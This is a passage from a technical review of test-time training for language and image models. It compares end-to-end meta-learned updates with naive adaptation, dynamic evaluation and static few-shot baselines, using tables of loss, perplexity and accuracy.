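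Clark and colleagues tested the layer on WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia. One base model was a Transformer with sparse attention and 121 million weights. The other was Transformer-XL, a released model with 257 million weights. They added the layer to Transformer-XL and then fine-tuned for only 20,000 steps. The table gives perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, on the development texts.

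| Version | Sparse Transformer | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| No fast weights | 25.1 | 17.3 |
| Layer trained statically, updated at test time | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Layer trained end-to-end | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Only the output layer's bias updated | 25.0 | 17.3 |
| Dynamic evaluation of the whole network | 22.4 | 15.8 |

The statically trained layer, which is the naive arm, reduced loss by 36 per cent as much as the end-to-end arm on the sparse Transformer and 42 per cent as much on Transformer-XL. That is much more than "slightly better", and the comparison isn't perfectly even, because the naive arm had one step size, tuned on the same development texts, while the end-to-end arm learned a separate step size for every weight matrix.

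Dynamic evaluation, which updates every weight of a statically trained network, did as well as the end-to-end layer. So end-to-end training made up for updating only a few weights, and an ordinary model could get the same result by updating all of them, but more slowly. On one graphics processor, Transformer-XL processed 1,575 tokens per second without updates, 1,340 with the fast-weight layer and 510 with dynamic evaluation. The experiment didn't measure how well a network would do if researchers trained it end-to-end and updated all of its weights.

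*Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) describes fast weights computed by gradient steps as the desirable model, but does not train with them because it would be impractical to run separate inner updates for every example in a batch. It reports dynamic evaluation as a proxy instead. It also cites earlier findings that Transformers adapt well to a text without changing their weights, which leaves less room for dynamic evaluation to improve them.

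Clark and colleagues found that their layer helped most towards the end of a text, on rare tokens and on tokens that had already occurred. It made predictions slightly worse on a token's first appearance, but improved them overall because about 70 per cent of the tokens in WikiText-103 are repeats. In early experiments the benefit shrank as models grew, and Clark and colleagues thought it unlikely that an add-on of this kind would substantially improve models the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

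Tandon and colleagues blame the position of the layer. In their experiments, placing the fast weights between attention layers, rather than only at the end of the network, was critical for keeping the gain on larger models.

### Three billion weights

In their main runs, Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens, about three times the usual amount for that size. They pre-trained each model on 8,000-token texts from DCLM, then fine-tuned five copies on books, one for each text length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured the loss on held-out books.

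The experiments compared the end-to-end model with six others. Three were Transformers: one with full attention, one with an 8,000-token sliding window, and one with five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. Two were recurrent models, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token. The last was an earlier form of test-time training with a separate reconstruction loss in each layer.

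The end-to-end model's loss was below that of full attention by about the same margin at every length. All the other models did worse relative to full attention as texts grew longer, and the plain sliding window, the design on which the end-to-end model builds, was worst at 128,000 tokens. Beyond 32,000 tokens, the loss of the sliding-window model, both recurrent models and the layer-wise method also rose in absolute terms. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning batches, which contain fewer texts when the texts are longer, making the gradients noisier. Models that can't use the extra context have no gain to offset this noise.

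On an Nvidia H100 chip, the end-to-end model processed a text of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention, although it trains more slowly on short texts.

The researchers then varied the design on models with 760 million weights. Their architecture differs a little from a plain Transformer because each block with an updated MLP also has a second, static MLP to protect what the model learned in pre-training. Without updates, this model's loss was 2.825, almost the same as the plain Transformer's 2.827. With end-to-end training and updates, the loss fell to 2.805. The researchers treat differences of 0.001 as noise, so nearly all of the improvement comes from updating the model at test time and training it for those updates. The texts in this test were no longer than the attention window, so the method improved a model that could already attend to the entire text.

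The number of updated layers mattered a great deal on long texts. When only the last one or three of the models' 24 layers were updated, the loss became worse than full attention's as texts grew. With the last six updated, it kept pace, and updating twelve did about as well. The poor result for a single layer fits the experience of Clark and colleagues with one layer at the end of the network, since only the updated weights can store text that has left the window.

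The advantage over full attention shrank as the models grew towards 760 million weights and as the training data grew towards 48 billion tokens. Beyond those points it stayed roughly level, though it still fell slightly with model size. Tandon and colleagues expect that decline to disappear in larger models. Gated DeltaNet followed the same pattern, and they suggest this may be because Transformers with full attention do badly when training is short. If so, part of the advantage at smaller scales came from a weak baseline. Switching from an older tokenizer to a newer one also widened the margin by about 0.01 at 3 billion weights, a large change compared with the total gain of 0.022 at 760 million.

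The method fails at retrieval. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, the model has to find a short string, the passkey, hidden in a long irrelevant text. The table gives the share of passkeys that the 3-billion-weight models retrieved and the share of the text that fits in an 8,000-token window.

| Text length in tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
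| Sliding window, no updates | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| End-to-end | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Share of text in the window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The end-to-end model found the passkey about as often as the passkey was in the window, so the updates stored nothing usable about it. In two harder versions of the test at 128,000 tokens, the end-to-end model scored 0.05 and 0.03, against 0.86 and 0.64 for full attention. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression. Training also did little to encourage the model to keep such details, because a random string that occurs once hardly affects the average loss on books. E²-TTT, which is also trained end to end but has a different inner loop, retrieved most passkeys from outside its window, so the failure isn't inherent in end-to-end training.

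When the model writes a long text, it updates on its own output. Tandon and colleagues gave their models 8,000 tokens of a book, had them write 8,000 more, and measured the loss of the new text under a separate language model, Qwen-3-8B. The end-to-end model's text had a lower loss than the full-attention model's text. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, extended such runs to 128,000 tokens and periodically measured the loss on human-written passages. Over the first 8,000 generated tokens, keeping or discarding the updates on the model's own text made little difference.

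By the end, keeping the updates had raised the loss by 3.01 in a model with 125 million weights, 6.00 in one with 760 million, and 0.40 in the released model with 3 billion. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the text instead, more than 98 per cent of the increase disappeared in the two smaller models. The increase therefore came from a feedback loop in which each update changes the text that the model learns from next. The outer loop of training had never simulated this feedback, because it ran the updates on human-written documents.

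### Ahead before the first update

The end-to-end model makes its first update after 1,000 tokens. Until then, it differs from a Transformer with full attention only in its weights. Yet Tandon and colleagues found that its loss on these tokens was already much lower than the Transformer's. Over a whole text, most of its advantage came from the earlier tokens, and the two models' losses were nearly equal at the end.

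This was true of both the models fine-tuned on texts of 32,000 tokens and those fine-tuned on texts of 128,000. The curves for the longer texts look like a stretched copy of the curves for the shorter ones, so full attention did not overtake soon after 32,000 tokens, even though the shorter texts alone might suggest it would.

The paper's explanation is that a static model needs weights that work for every position in the text, whereas the end-to-end model's starting weights only have to work for the first chunk.

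This is consistent with the two objectives. If both kinds of training reached their minima, the static model would have the lowest average loss over whole texts that any fixed weights could achieve. With its updates switched off, the end-to-end model also has fixed weights, so it should do no better than the static model over whole texts. The static model could still do worse than the end-to-end model on the first chunk, because its training may trade accuracy there for accuracy on later chunks.

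On eleven streams of human-written text, Luo and colleagues found that updating the model at test time lowered the loss by 0.034 compared with making no updates. That is more than the 0.020 by which the end-to-end model with 760 million weights beat its static counterpart, as one would expect if the end-to-end model without updates were worse than the static one. But the two figures come from different models and texts, so they are only weak evidence for this.

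A stricter test of this explanation would be to train a static model on only the first 1,000 tokens of each text. If the lower loss comes from specialising in openings, that model should match the end-to-end one over those tokens. Tandon and colleagues don't report such a model. The simulated updates may help the outer loop find better weights for some other reason.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, interpret the same curves less favourably. They traced the curves from the published figure up to 8,000 tokens, a range in which no text has yet left the attention window. The gap to full attention exists before the first update and stays about constant through later updates. If each update taught the model something that attention over the same text had missed, one would expect the gap to widen.

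Another objection is that the comparison gives the end-to-end model more memory. In the model with 3 billion weights, each text needs its own fast weights, which take up about 1.3 gigabytes on top of 2.5 gigabytes of keys and values for an 8,000-token window. This makes the memory per text about 52 per cent larger than the plain Transformer's. Storing the fast weights at 16-bit precision, like the keys and values, instead of 32-bit would halve the extra memory, but might round away very small updates.

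The updates may still be helping even though the gap is constant. If the starting weights really are specialised for the opening, the lead should shrink in later chunks unless the updates maintain it. On long texts, the sliding-window model without updates also falls far behind, while the end-to-end model doesn't. But the constant gap counts against the stronger idea that a model can learn more from a text through gradient steps than through attention, at least while the text is still in the window.

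Lee and colleagues propose an alternative that shows the pattern they looked for. Their models pause every 256 tokens to "sleep", rerunning the network over the latest window up to three times and using the result to refine its stored keys and values. During the first window, these models have a higher loss than a model that doesn't sleep. Their loss then drops at each pause, and their lead grows as the text goes on. On recent code, a model with one extra pass needed 2.1 times less context to match the ordinary model's loss at 16,000 tokens, and one with three extra passes needed 2.4 times less.

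Sleep is also trained end to end. The outer loop scores the predictions that follow each pause and backpropagates through all the extra passes, which takes roughly two to four times the training compute. So the objection is to the inner loop itself, not to simulating it during training. Lee and colleagues suspect that a network learns less from a few examples with a fixed rule, a single gradient step on next-token loss, than with an update it has learned.

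### The control at scale

The table lists the experiments that vary updating at test time, training for those updates, or both. The figures are perplexity for Clark and colleagues, accuracy in per cent for Feng and colleagues (on texts of 64,000 tokens) and loss for the rest.

| Experiment | Static, no updates | Static, updated | End-to-end, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues, two blocks without attention | worst | slightly better | near full attention |
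| Clark and colleagues, 121 million weights | 25.1 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| Tandon and colleagues, 760 million weights | 2.825 | not run | 2.805 |
| Feng and colleagues, 4 billion weights | 74.3 | not run | 78.7 |

Only the two smallest experiments have all three entries. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained the same large language model both ways and updated both versions at test time. The large runs of Tandon and colleagues show that combining end-to-end training with test-time updates beats using neither, but they don't measure how much of the gain an ordinary model would get from the updates alone.

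*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) comes closest to filling the missing column. It updates released models that had no special training. Its inner loop resembles that of Tandon and colleagues. It takes one gradient step per 128 tokens on the output matrices of the MLPs in the last quarter of the network, with a 2,000-token attention window.

Updates lowered the loss of three Transformers on books of 32,000 tokens by 0.15 to 0.23, or 5 to 8 per cent, and the loss fell on every book. For one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, Saka also tried the full 32,000-token context without updates. The loss was 3.091, compared with 3.093 for the short window without updates and 2.922 for the short window with them. Luo and colleagues updated another ordinary model, Qwen3-4B, on real text with Adam, a common optimiser, and its loss fell by 0.17.

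These gains look much larger than the 0.02 from end-to-end training, but the settings are too different to rank the methods. The books come from PG-19, a collection of older Project Gutenberg books, and Saka concludes that the updates mostly shift the models' predictions towards a book's vocabulary and style. Tandon and colleagues had already fine-tuned their long-text models on books, which would leave less to gain from such a shift. Still, although naive training barely helped in the network without attention, these results make it hard to assume the same for a large Transformer.

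The size of the gain also depends on the model's other forms of memory. In two models that combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, the same updates lowered the loss by less than 1 per cent. Saka's explanation is that those layers already adapt to the text as they process it.

The naive method also fails on retrieval. In a 4,000-token retrieval test, Qwen3-4B answered 84 per cent of the questions with the full text in context, 32 per cent with only the last 2,000 tokens, and 31 per cent with those 2,000 tokens after updating on the full text. Saka says end-to-end models do better and includes the method of Tandon and colleagues among them. This holds for the method of Feng and colleagues, but Tandon and colleagues' own needle tests show no such improvement.

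The missing control would need no further training, because Tandon and colleagues already have static sliding-window models at every text length. They would only have to run the updates on those models and search for a suitable inner learning rate.

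## When the model adapts on one loss and is judged on another

When a language model predicts text, its inner loop can lower the same loss the model is judged on, because each new token is the correct answer to the previous prediction. Other inputs don't include the correct answers. A photograph has no label, and a long report doesn't come with answers to the questions a user will ask about it. To adapt to such an input, the model has to lower some other loss, and the update helps only if it also improves the predictions the model is judged on.

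Adapting on one loss and being judged on another is a problem in the inner loop. Naive training has a separate problem in the outer loop, which ignores the updates. Dynamic evaluation has only the outer-loop problem, because it adapts on the same loss it is judged on. The test-time training that Sun and colleagues introduced for photographs has both, because the model adapts by predicting rotations but is judged on classification, and training never simulates an update.

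Call the loss that counts the main loss, $\ell_m$, and the loss that the model can compute at test time the auxiliary loss, $\ell_s$. By the first-order expansion used earlier, a small step on the auxiliary loss changes the main loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_m(W_0)\cdot\nabla\ell_s(W_0).$$

If the model adapted and was judged on the same loss for the same example, the dot product of the two gradients would be the gradient's squared length, and a small enough step could only help. Two chunks of one text have different losses, but they share names, a subject and a style, so the dot product of their gradients tends to be positive. Two different tasks on one photograph share only the photograph and some of the network's weights. Whether the dot product is positive then depends on how the network computes the two outputs, and therefore on its training.

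The guarantee for naive training on convex losses is also much less useful here, because the regret bound only limits the loss that the model adapts on. If a naively trained classifier adapts by predicting rotations, the bound limits its rotation loss but not its classification loss.

### When a step on one loss lowers another

Sun and colleagues' network has shared lower layers and two branches on top, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the rotation. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. At test time, the rotation loss is used to update the shared layers, and the classification branch then uses the changed features.

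They illustrate the mechanism with a small linear network, and here is a numerical version. Let the shared layer produce two features, $A = (1,1)$, for some input. The main output is $v\cdot A$ with $v = (1,0)$, the auxiliary output is $w\cdot A$, and each loss is half the squared error. The table compares three choices of $w$, all of which give an auxiliary output of 1. Suppose 1 was the correct output for both tasks throughout training. All three networks then have a joint loss of zero, so joint training does not determine $w$.

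At test time the data changes, and the correct output for both tasks is now 2. Both losses are 0.5. The model takes one step on the auxiliary loss with learning rate 0.1, which adds $0.1w$ to $A$.

| Auxiliary weights $w$ | $v\cdot w$ | Auxiliary loss after the step | Main loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0.405 | 0.500 |
| $(-1, 2)$ | −1 | 0.125 | 0.605 |

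The auxiliary loss falls in every row, but the main loss falls only in the first. In the last row, the model improves most on the auxiliary task and gets worse at the main task. Nothing in the joint training objective favors the first network.

Sun and colleagues prove a general condition for the step to help. The main loss must be convex in the weights and $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Neither loss may have a gradient longer than $G$. If the learning rate is $\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ for some positive $\epsilon$, then a single step on the auxiliary loss strictly lowers the main loss for every labelled example on which

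$$\nabla\ell_m\cdot\nabla\ell_s > \epsilon.$$

The reason is short. Smoothness implies that

$$\ell_m(W - \eta\nabla\ell_s) \le \ell_m(W) - \eta\,\nabla\ell_m\cdot\nabla\ell_s + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla\ell_s\|^2.$$

With the stated learning rate, the second term on the right lowers the loss by more than $\epsilon^2/(\beta G^2)$, and the third adds back at most half that amount. The calculation doesn't use convexity, so the result holds for any smooth main loss. Agreement between the two gradients is the harder requirement to meet. Checking it requires the gradient of the main loss, which depends on the label, so we can't check at deployment whether a particular step will help.

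Sun and colleagues could check this because they had the labels for their test sets. They used 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each version, they compared the average dot product of the two losses' gradients with the improvement from test-time training. The correlation was 0.93 when the model discarded its updates after each image and 0.89 when it kept them. So in a deep network, too, gradient agreement predicts fairly accurately where the updates will help.

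They also found that adapting on video frames raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5 to 21.6 per cent and on ships from 66.7 to 77.8, but left accuracy on airplanes at 70.2. Many airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal how the image was rotated, and an airplane against the sky often has no obvious right way up. The auxiliary task was therefore trivial for some of these images and impossible for others, and neither kind gives the model a useful gradient.

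### Training the gradients to agree

Running the update inside training makes agreement part of what the outer loop optimises. The end-to-end objective for this setting is the main loss after a step on the auxiliary loss,

$$\ell_m\big(W_0 - \eta\nabla\ell_s(W_0)\big).$$

Labels are available in training, so the outer loop can compute the adapted loss. In the linear example, this loss would be lower for $w = (1,0)$ than for the other two choices, but only if the training data contained shifted inputs. On inputs that the network already fits perfectly, the auxiliary gradient is zero, so the adaptation step changes nothing and all three networks have the same adapted loss.

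*MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) uses such a training method with simulated shifts. Each task is a batch of eight images that all receive the same random blur, brightness change and noise. The inner loop takes one step on an auxiliary loss, a variant of BYOL, which is a method for learning image features without labels. To compute this loss, the inner loop makes two differently cropped and recoloured copies of each image, and the network is trained to predict its representation of one copy from the other. The outer loop minimises the adapted network's classification loss plus a tenth of the auxiliary loss.

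Bartler and colleagues also trained a network jointly on both losses, with the same architecture and the same distortions but no inner loop. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 at their most severe. The first row shows the results of Sun and colleagues.

| Training | Auxiliary task | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Rotation | 66.7 | 69.0 |
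| Joint | Matching two copies | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| End-to-end | Matching two copies | 71.4 | 75.6 |

Joint training was enough for the updates to help when the auxiliary task was rotation, but not when it was the matching task. With matching, adapting lowered accuracy on nine of the 15 corruptions, including a drop of almost three points on pixelated images. Poorly chosen settings are probably not the whole explanation, because Bartler and colleagues had tuned the jointly trained model separately, and taking ten steps instead of one made the results worse.

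With end-to-end training, the same auxiliary task instead produced a gain of 4.2 points, with an improvement on every corruption. As in the two-task example with quadratic losses, the starting point that gives better results after adaptation performs worse before it.

The net benefit is smaller than 4.2 points. The fair baseline is the jointly trained network without updating, which scores 74.0, so end-to-end training and adaptation together add 1.6 points. Joint training and the distortions had already added 9.7 points over a plain classifier. On CIFAR-100, the jointly trained network fell from 39.4 per cent to 39.1 after updating, while the end-to-end network rose from 39.3 to 40.3. Some of the training distortions resemble the test corruptions, which raises both networks' scores, but the comparison between them is still fair.

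### An auxiliary loss that the outer loop designs

The auxiliary tasks for photographs are fixed in advance, so the outer loop can only find weights that suit them. Several recent language models give the outer loop more freedom. In the layers mentioned earlier, their fast weights learn to map one internal representation to another, a scheme called key-value binding.

Each such layer has a small network $g$ with fast weights $W$. Two matrices of slow weights, $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$, turn the layer's input $x_t$ for token $t$ into a key and a value. At test time the layer takes a gradient step on

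$$\ell_t(W) = \|g(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t\|^2,$$

so $g$ learns to produce the value when given the key. A third matrix turns the input into a query, and the layer's output is what the updated $g$ returns for that query. If the query resembles an earlier key, the output resembles that key's value. Attention does the same with an explicit list of keys and values, whereas $g$ holds the associations in its weights.

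The inner loss here is a reconstruction error inside one layer, which doesn't matter to users in itself. Only the outer loop connects this loss to next-token prediction, and it can do so because it determines the keys and values.

Naive training could not make these layers work. The matrix $\theta_V$ appears only in the inner loss, so the unadapted loss doesn't depend on it and its gradient is zero. If the inner loss is added to the training objective, as joint training does for photographs, the layer can set $\theta_V$ to zero and let $g$ output zero, which gives a perfect reconstruction but stores nothing. End-to-end training runs the updates and differentiates through them, so $\theta_V$ gets a gradient from the prediction loss and the outer loop can look for values worth storing.

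First-order MAML has the same problem. It treats each update as a constant added to the weights, so weights that affect the outer loss only through the update get no gradient. These include $\theta_V$ and the auxiliary weights $w$ in the linear example. When the inner and outer losses were the same, first-order MAML still favoured gradient agreement, at half strength. That result relied on the two losses being interchangeable, so it no longer holds.

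An end-to-end outer loop can therefore make a mismatched inner loss useful, and Tandon and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain the mismatch still prevents. They started from the key-value layers of Zhang et al. and changed one thing at a time until they had their own model. All the models have 760 million weights, and the loss is measured on web texts of 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
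|---|---|
| Transformer with a sliding window, no updates | 2.827 |
| Key-value layers of Zhang et al. | 2.818 |
| The same, with a simpler output rule | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss in place of the layer-wise losses | 2.806 |
| The same, with larger fast weights in fewer layers | 2.805 |

Every adapting model in this table was trained with an end-to-end outer loop, so the drop from 2.819 to 2.806 comes from changing the inner loss, not from how training prepared the model to adapt. The layer-wise loss accounts for about two fifths of the total improvement over the static Transformer, and the switch to next-token prediction accounts for nearly all the rest. The switch helped even though it removed $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$, which left the outer loop fewer parameters to adjust.

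Each update on the next-token loss takes more computation because the gradient has to be backpropagated from the top of the network. The fourth model, which updates a small network in every layer, took 0.017 seconds to process 1,000 tokens. Updating only the last quarter of the layers, with about five times as many fast weights in total, halved that time without changing the loss.

These texts fit within the attention window, so the comparison doesn't test memory for text that has left it. E²-TTT, which also uses layer-wise losses, was far better than the final model here at retrieving passkeys from outside the window. Matching the inner loss to the score improved average prediction in these experiments, but this doesn't show which inner loss is best at storing a particular fact.

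### Studying a text and answering without it

Key-value layers still receive a new token to predict after every update. The mismatch is worse in question answering, where the model adapts on one kind of text and has to produce another. A model that has lowered its next-token loss on a report may have picked up the report's vocabulary and style without being able to answer questions about it. In Saka's experiments, updates lowered the next-token loss of ordinary language models but did not improve retrieval.

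*PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) trains models for this situation. The inner loss is the next-token loss on the text, and the updates change only a low-rank adapter. The outer loss is the next-token loss on the correct answer, given the question but not the text. Since the model has to answer from what the adapter stored, the outer loop has to find a starting adapter whose updates store facts in a form the model can use to answer questions.

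To keep the inner loop short, the method cuts the text into segments of about 256 tokens and takes four steps, each on all the segments at once. It takes four steps whether the text has 8,000 tokens (32 segments) or 32,000 (128 segments). The outer loop also learns a separate learning rate for every layer and step, and a small network that weights each token in the inner loss. As with key-value binding, training shapes the inner loss as well as the starting point.

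Chen and colleagues compared this with the same models fine-tuned in the usual way, to answer with the whole text in their context. They trained both versions on texts of 8,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over eight tasks, including finding facts scattered through web pages, answering questions from several documents, and comparing records in a list of students.

| Model and text length | Text in context, static | Text in the adapter |
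|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights, 8,000 tokens | 57.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights, 32,000 tokens | 41.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, 8,000 tokens | 66.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, 32,000 tokens | 54.5 | 70.9 |

The advantage is large, and it grows on texts four times as long as those in training. But the baseline never updates its weights, so the table shows the combined effect of adapting and of training to adapt. Chen and colleagues don't report giving the same updates to an adapter that wasn't trained to adapt.

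Their closest experiment varies how accurately the outer loop computes its gradient. On an easy task, which asks for one fact from a short text, accuracy was 100 per cent when they differentiated through all four inner steps, the last three or the last two. It was 98.8 per cent with only the last step. Without second derivatives it fell to 92.4 per cent, hardly better than the 91.1 per cent that the static model reached on texts of 1,000 tokens with the text in its context. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to need at least one exact step, as one would expect if the outer loop has to change what the updates store. The task is too easy to show whether the earlier steps matter. Memory limits kept Chen and colleagues from testing the full gradient on long texts.

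### Removing the trained starting point

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* applies nearly the same method to mathematics and includes the ablation missing from PERK. The model receives up to eight attempts at a problem, written by other models. The inner loop takes gradient steps on the next-token loss of these attempts, again updating a low-rank adapter. The model then solves the problem without seeing the attempts, and the outer loss is the next-token loss on a reference solution by a stronger model.

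In the hardest setting, all eight attempts end in a wrong answer, so copying or voting can't succeed. Averaged over ten mathematics and science benchmarks, the method solved 23.6 per cent of the problems with a 1.7-billion-weight model and 40.8 per cent with a 4-billion-weight model. The best competing method, which reads the attempts in its context, solved 13.0 and 19.6 per cent.

The paper then removes parts of the training. The table gives the smaller model's results in this setting on four of the benchmarks, in per cent, with a simple average in the last column.

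| Starting adapter | Updates | AIME 2026 | Apex 2025 | ArXivMath | HMMT 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Yes | 5.0 | 0 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| End-to-end | No | 16.7 | 0 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| End-to-end | Yes | 26.7 | 16.7 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 21.3 |

The updates achieved little without the trained starting point. The larger model averaged 10.0 per cent when it started from an untrained adapter and 39.7 per cent when it started from the trained one. The trained starting point was also not much use without the updates. The updates and the starting point depend on each other far more here than in next-token prediction, where updates alone gave Clark and colleagues around two fifths of the gain.

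A low-rank adapter shows why the starting point can matter so much. It is a product of two matrices, one of which starts at zero by default, so at first the adapter has no effect on the model's predictions, whatever the other matrix contains. But the other matrix determines what a gradient step will do, as $v$ does in the red-and-blue model at $(0, v)$. By default, that matrix is filled with random numbers, so there is no reason to expect a step on eight wrong solutions to lead to a right one.

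The ablation overstates what end-to-end training contributes, though. The outer loop prepared the trained adapter for the updates, but it also trained it on the reference solutions, which the untrained adapter never saw. A proper naive control would be trained on those solutions as a static model and then updated on the attempts. The paper tests only the static model, which averaged 3.0 per cent on the same four benchmarks with no updates at test time. The solutions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the 21.3, but updates might have raised the static model's score by more than they raised the untrained adapter's.

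Other controls test what the model learns from the updates. From the trained starting point, it solved 7.5 per cent of problems with no update and 22.0 per cent after updating on all eight attempts at each problem. Updating on eight copies of the question lowered the result to 5.4 per cent, and updating on attempts at other problems lowered it to 4.0 per cent. When each attempt updated a separate adapter and the answer was chosen by a vote over the eight results, the model solved 11.7 per cent. So the gain comes from the content of the attempts, and about two thirds of it appears only when all the attempts update the same weights.

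The outer loss can also be a reward for a correct final answer. Continuing the training with reinforcement learning raised the average in the hardest setting by 4.6 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 6.6 to 19.7 per cent before the updates and from 22.7 to 40.0 per cent after them. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the updates added about as much as they had before reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement came from higher accuracy before the updates and not from better use of the attempts.

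All these comparisons are with other ways of combining attempts. The same 1.7-billion-weight model, kept static and given no attempts, solved 28.5 per cent of the problems on average when allowed to reason for up to 16,000 tokens. That is 4.9 percentage points more than it solved after adapting on eight wrong attempts. When up to three of the eight were correct, the adapted model did about 7 points better than the static one.

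## Static training followed by adaptation

Developers who want a model to adapt at test time usually start with one already trained as a static model. Adapting it may well improve its performance, but that doesn't show that static training prepares a model for adaptation as well as end-to-end training does. To show that, researchers have to train two models on the same data, one with each method, and adapt both. They have done this many times with photographs, and static training has performed well. With language models, they have mostly compared a static model with and without test-time updates.

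### MAML's early lead

In few-shot image classification, a model gets a few labelled images from classes it has never seen and has to sort further images into those classes. A five-way one-shot task has five classes with one labelled image of each, and a five-way five-shot task has five labelled images of each. The usual benchmark, mini-ImageNet, contains 100 classes of small photographs. Researchers train on 64 and test on held-out classes.

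When Finn and colleagues introduced MAML in 2017, it scored 48.7 per cent on one-shot tasks and 63.1 per cent on five-shot tasks. A network trained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the labelled examples scored 28.9 and 49.8 per cent. Copying the label of the most similar labelled image worked better than fine-tuning, at 41.1 and 51.0 per cent. Finn and colleagues took both sets of baseline scores from an earlier paper.

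"Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks" (MAML) includes a control on its sine-wave tasks, a network trained on all the waves at once and then fine-tuned, with a tuned step size, on a few points from a new wave. This network overfitted the points and could not extend the curve beyond them. The MAML network could infer the other half of the curve even when all the points lay in one half of the range. It also kept improving over further gradient steps, although its training had simulated only one.

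### The baselines catch up

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, reran the main methods with the same networks and optimiser. Their static method trains a network to tell the training classes apart, with one output per class. For a new task, it freezes the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on the labelled images for 100 iterations.

Earlier versions of this baseline were trained without data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images). Adding it raised the baseline's score from 36.4 to 42.1 per cent on one-shot tasks and from 54.5 to 62.5 per cent on five-shot tasks. MAML, with the same augmentation, scored 46.5 and 62.7 per cent. Much of MAML's early lead had therefore come from the baseline's lack of augmentation.

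A variant with a cosine classifier, which compares the direction of an image's features with a learned direction for each class, did even better. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Chen and colleagues used first-order MAML throughout, after finding that it was as accurate as the full version on Omniglot.

| Test, with labelled images per class | Network | Static, linear classifier | Static, cosine classifier | MAML |
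|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | 4 layers | 42.1 | 48.2 | 46.5 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | 4 layers | 62.5 | 66.4 | 62.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | 18 layers | 51.8 | 51.9 | 49.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | 18 layers | 74.3 | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| Bird species, 1 | 18 layers | 65.5 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| Bird species, 5 | 18 layers | 82.9 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Trained on mini-ImageNet, tested on birds, 5 | 18 layers | 65.6 | 62.0 | 51.3 |
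| Omniglot characters, 1 | 4 layers | 94.9 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Trained on Omniglot, tested on Latin letters and digits, 1 | 4 layers | 63.9 | 64.7 | 72.0 |

A deeper network helped the static method much more than it helped MAML. On five-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, going from four layers to 18 added almost 12 points to the linear baseline and three to MAML. The static method's largest lead came when the networks were trained on general photographs and tested on birds. The guarantee for end-to-end training doesn't cover that case, because the test tasks come from a different distribution. Part of MAML's deficit there was due to too little adaptation. Its accuracy rose a good deal when Chen and colleagues gave it 100 steps at test time, the same number the static method used.

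On handwritten characters, MAML still clearly outperformed the static networks when given one example of each character, but the methods performed almost equally with five. Chen and colleagues attribute MAML's lead to overfitting in the static networks, which they trained on the characters without augmentation. So the result for photographs depends on details of ordinary training unrelated to adaptation.

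The static networks reached 95 per cent on Omniglot, far above naive training in the experiments of Collins and colleagues, who reused the same five outputs for every task. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 4,112 training classes its own output and then trained a new classifier. Their static training minimises the loss on one large task in which every class keeps its own label, rather than the naive objective over five-way tasks.

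In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) explicitly merged all the training tasks into a single classification problem. They trained a 12-layer network on it, froze the network, and fitted a logistic regression to its features for each new task. They also tried self-distillation, in which a second copy of the network learns from the first copy's output probabilities as well as from the labels.

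The original MAML network was far smaller than theirs, so the scores aren't comparable. MetaOptNet is a fairer comparison because it uses the same 12-layer architecture but trains it end to end, fitting a linear classifier for each task and differentiating through the solution. The table includes tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark whose test classes belong to different broad categories from its training classes.

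| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 1 image | Mini-ImageNet, 5 images | TieredImageNet, 1 image | TieredImageNet, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet, end-to-end | 62.6 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 81.6 |
| Static | 62.0 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 84.4 |
| Static with self-distillation | 64.8 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 86.0 |

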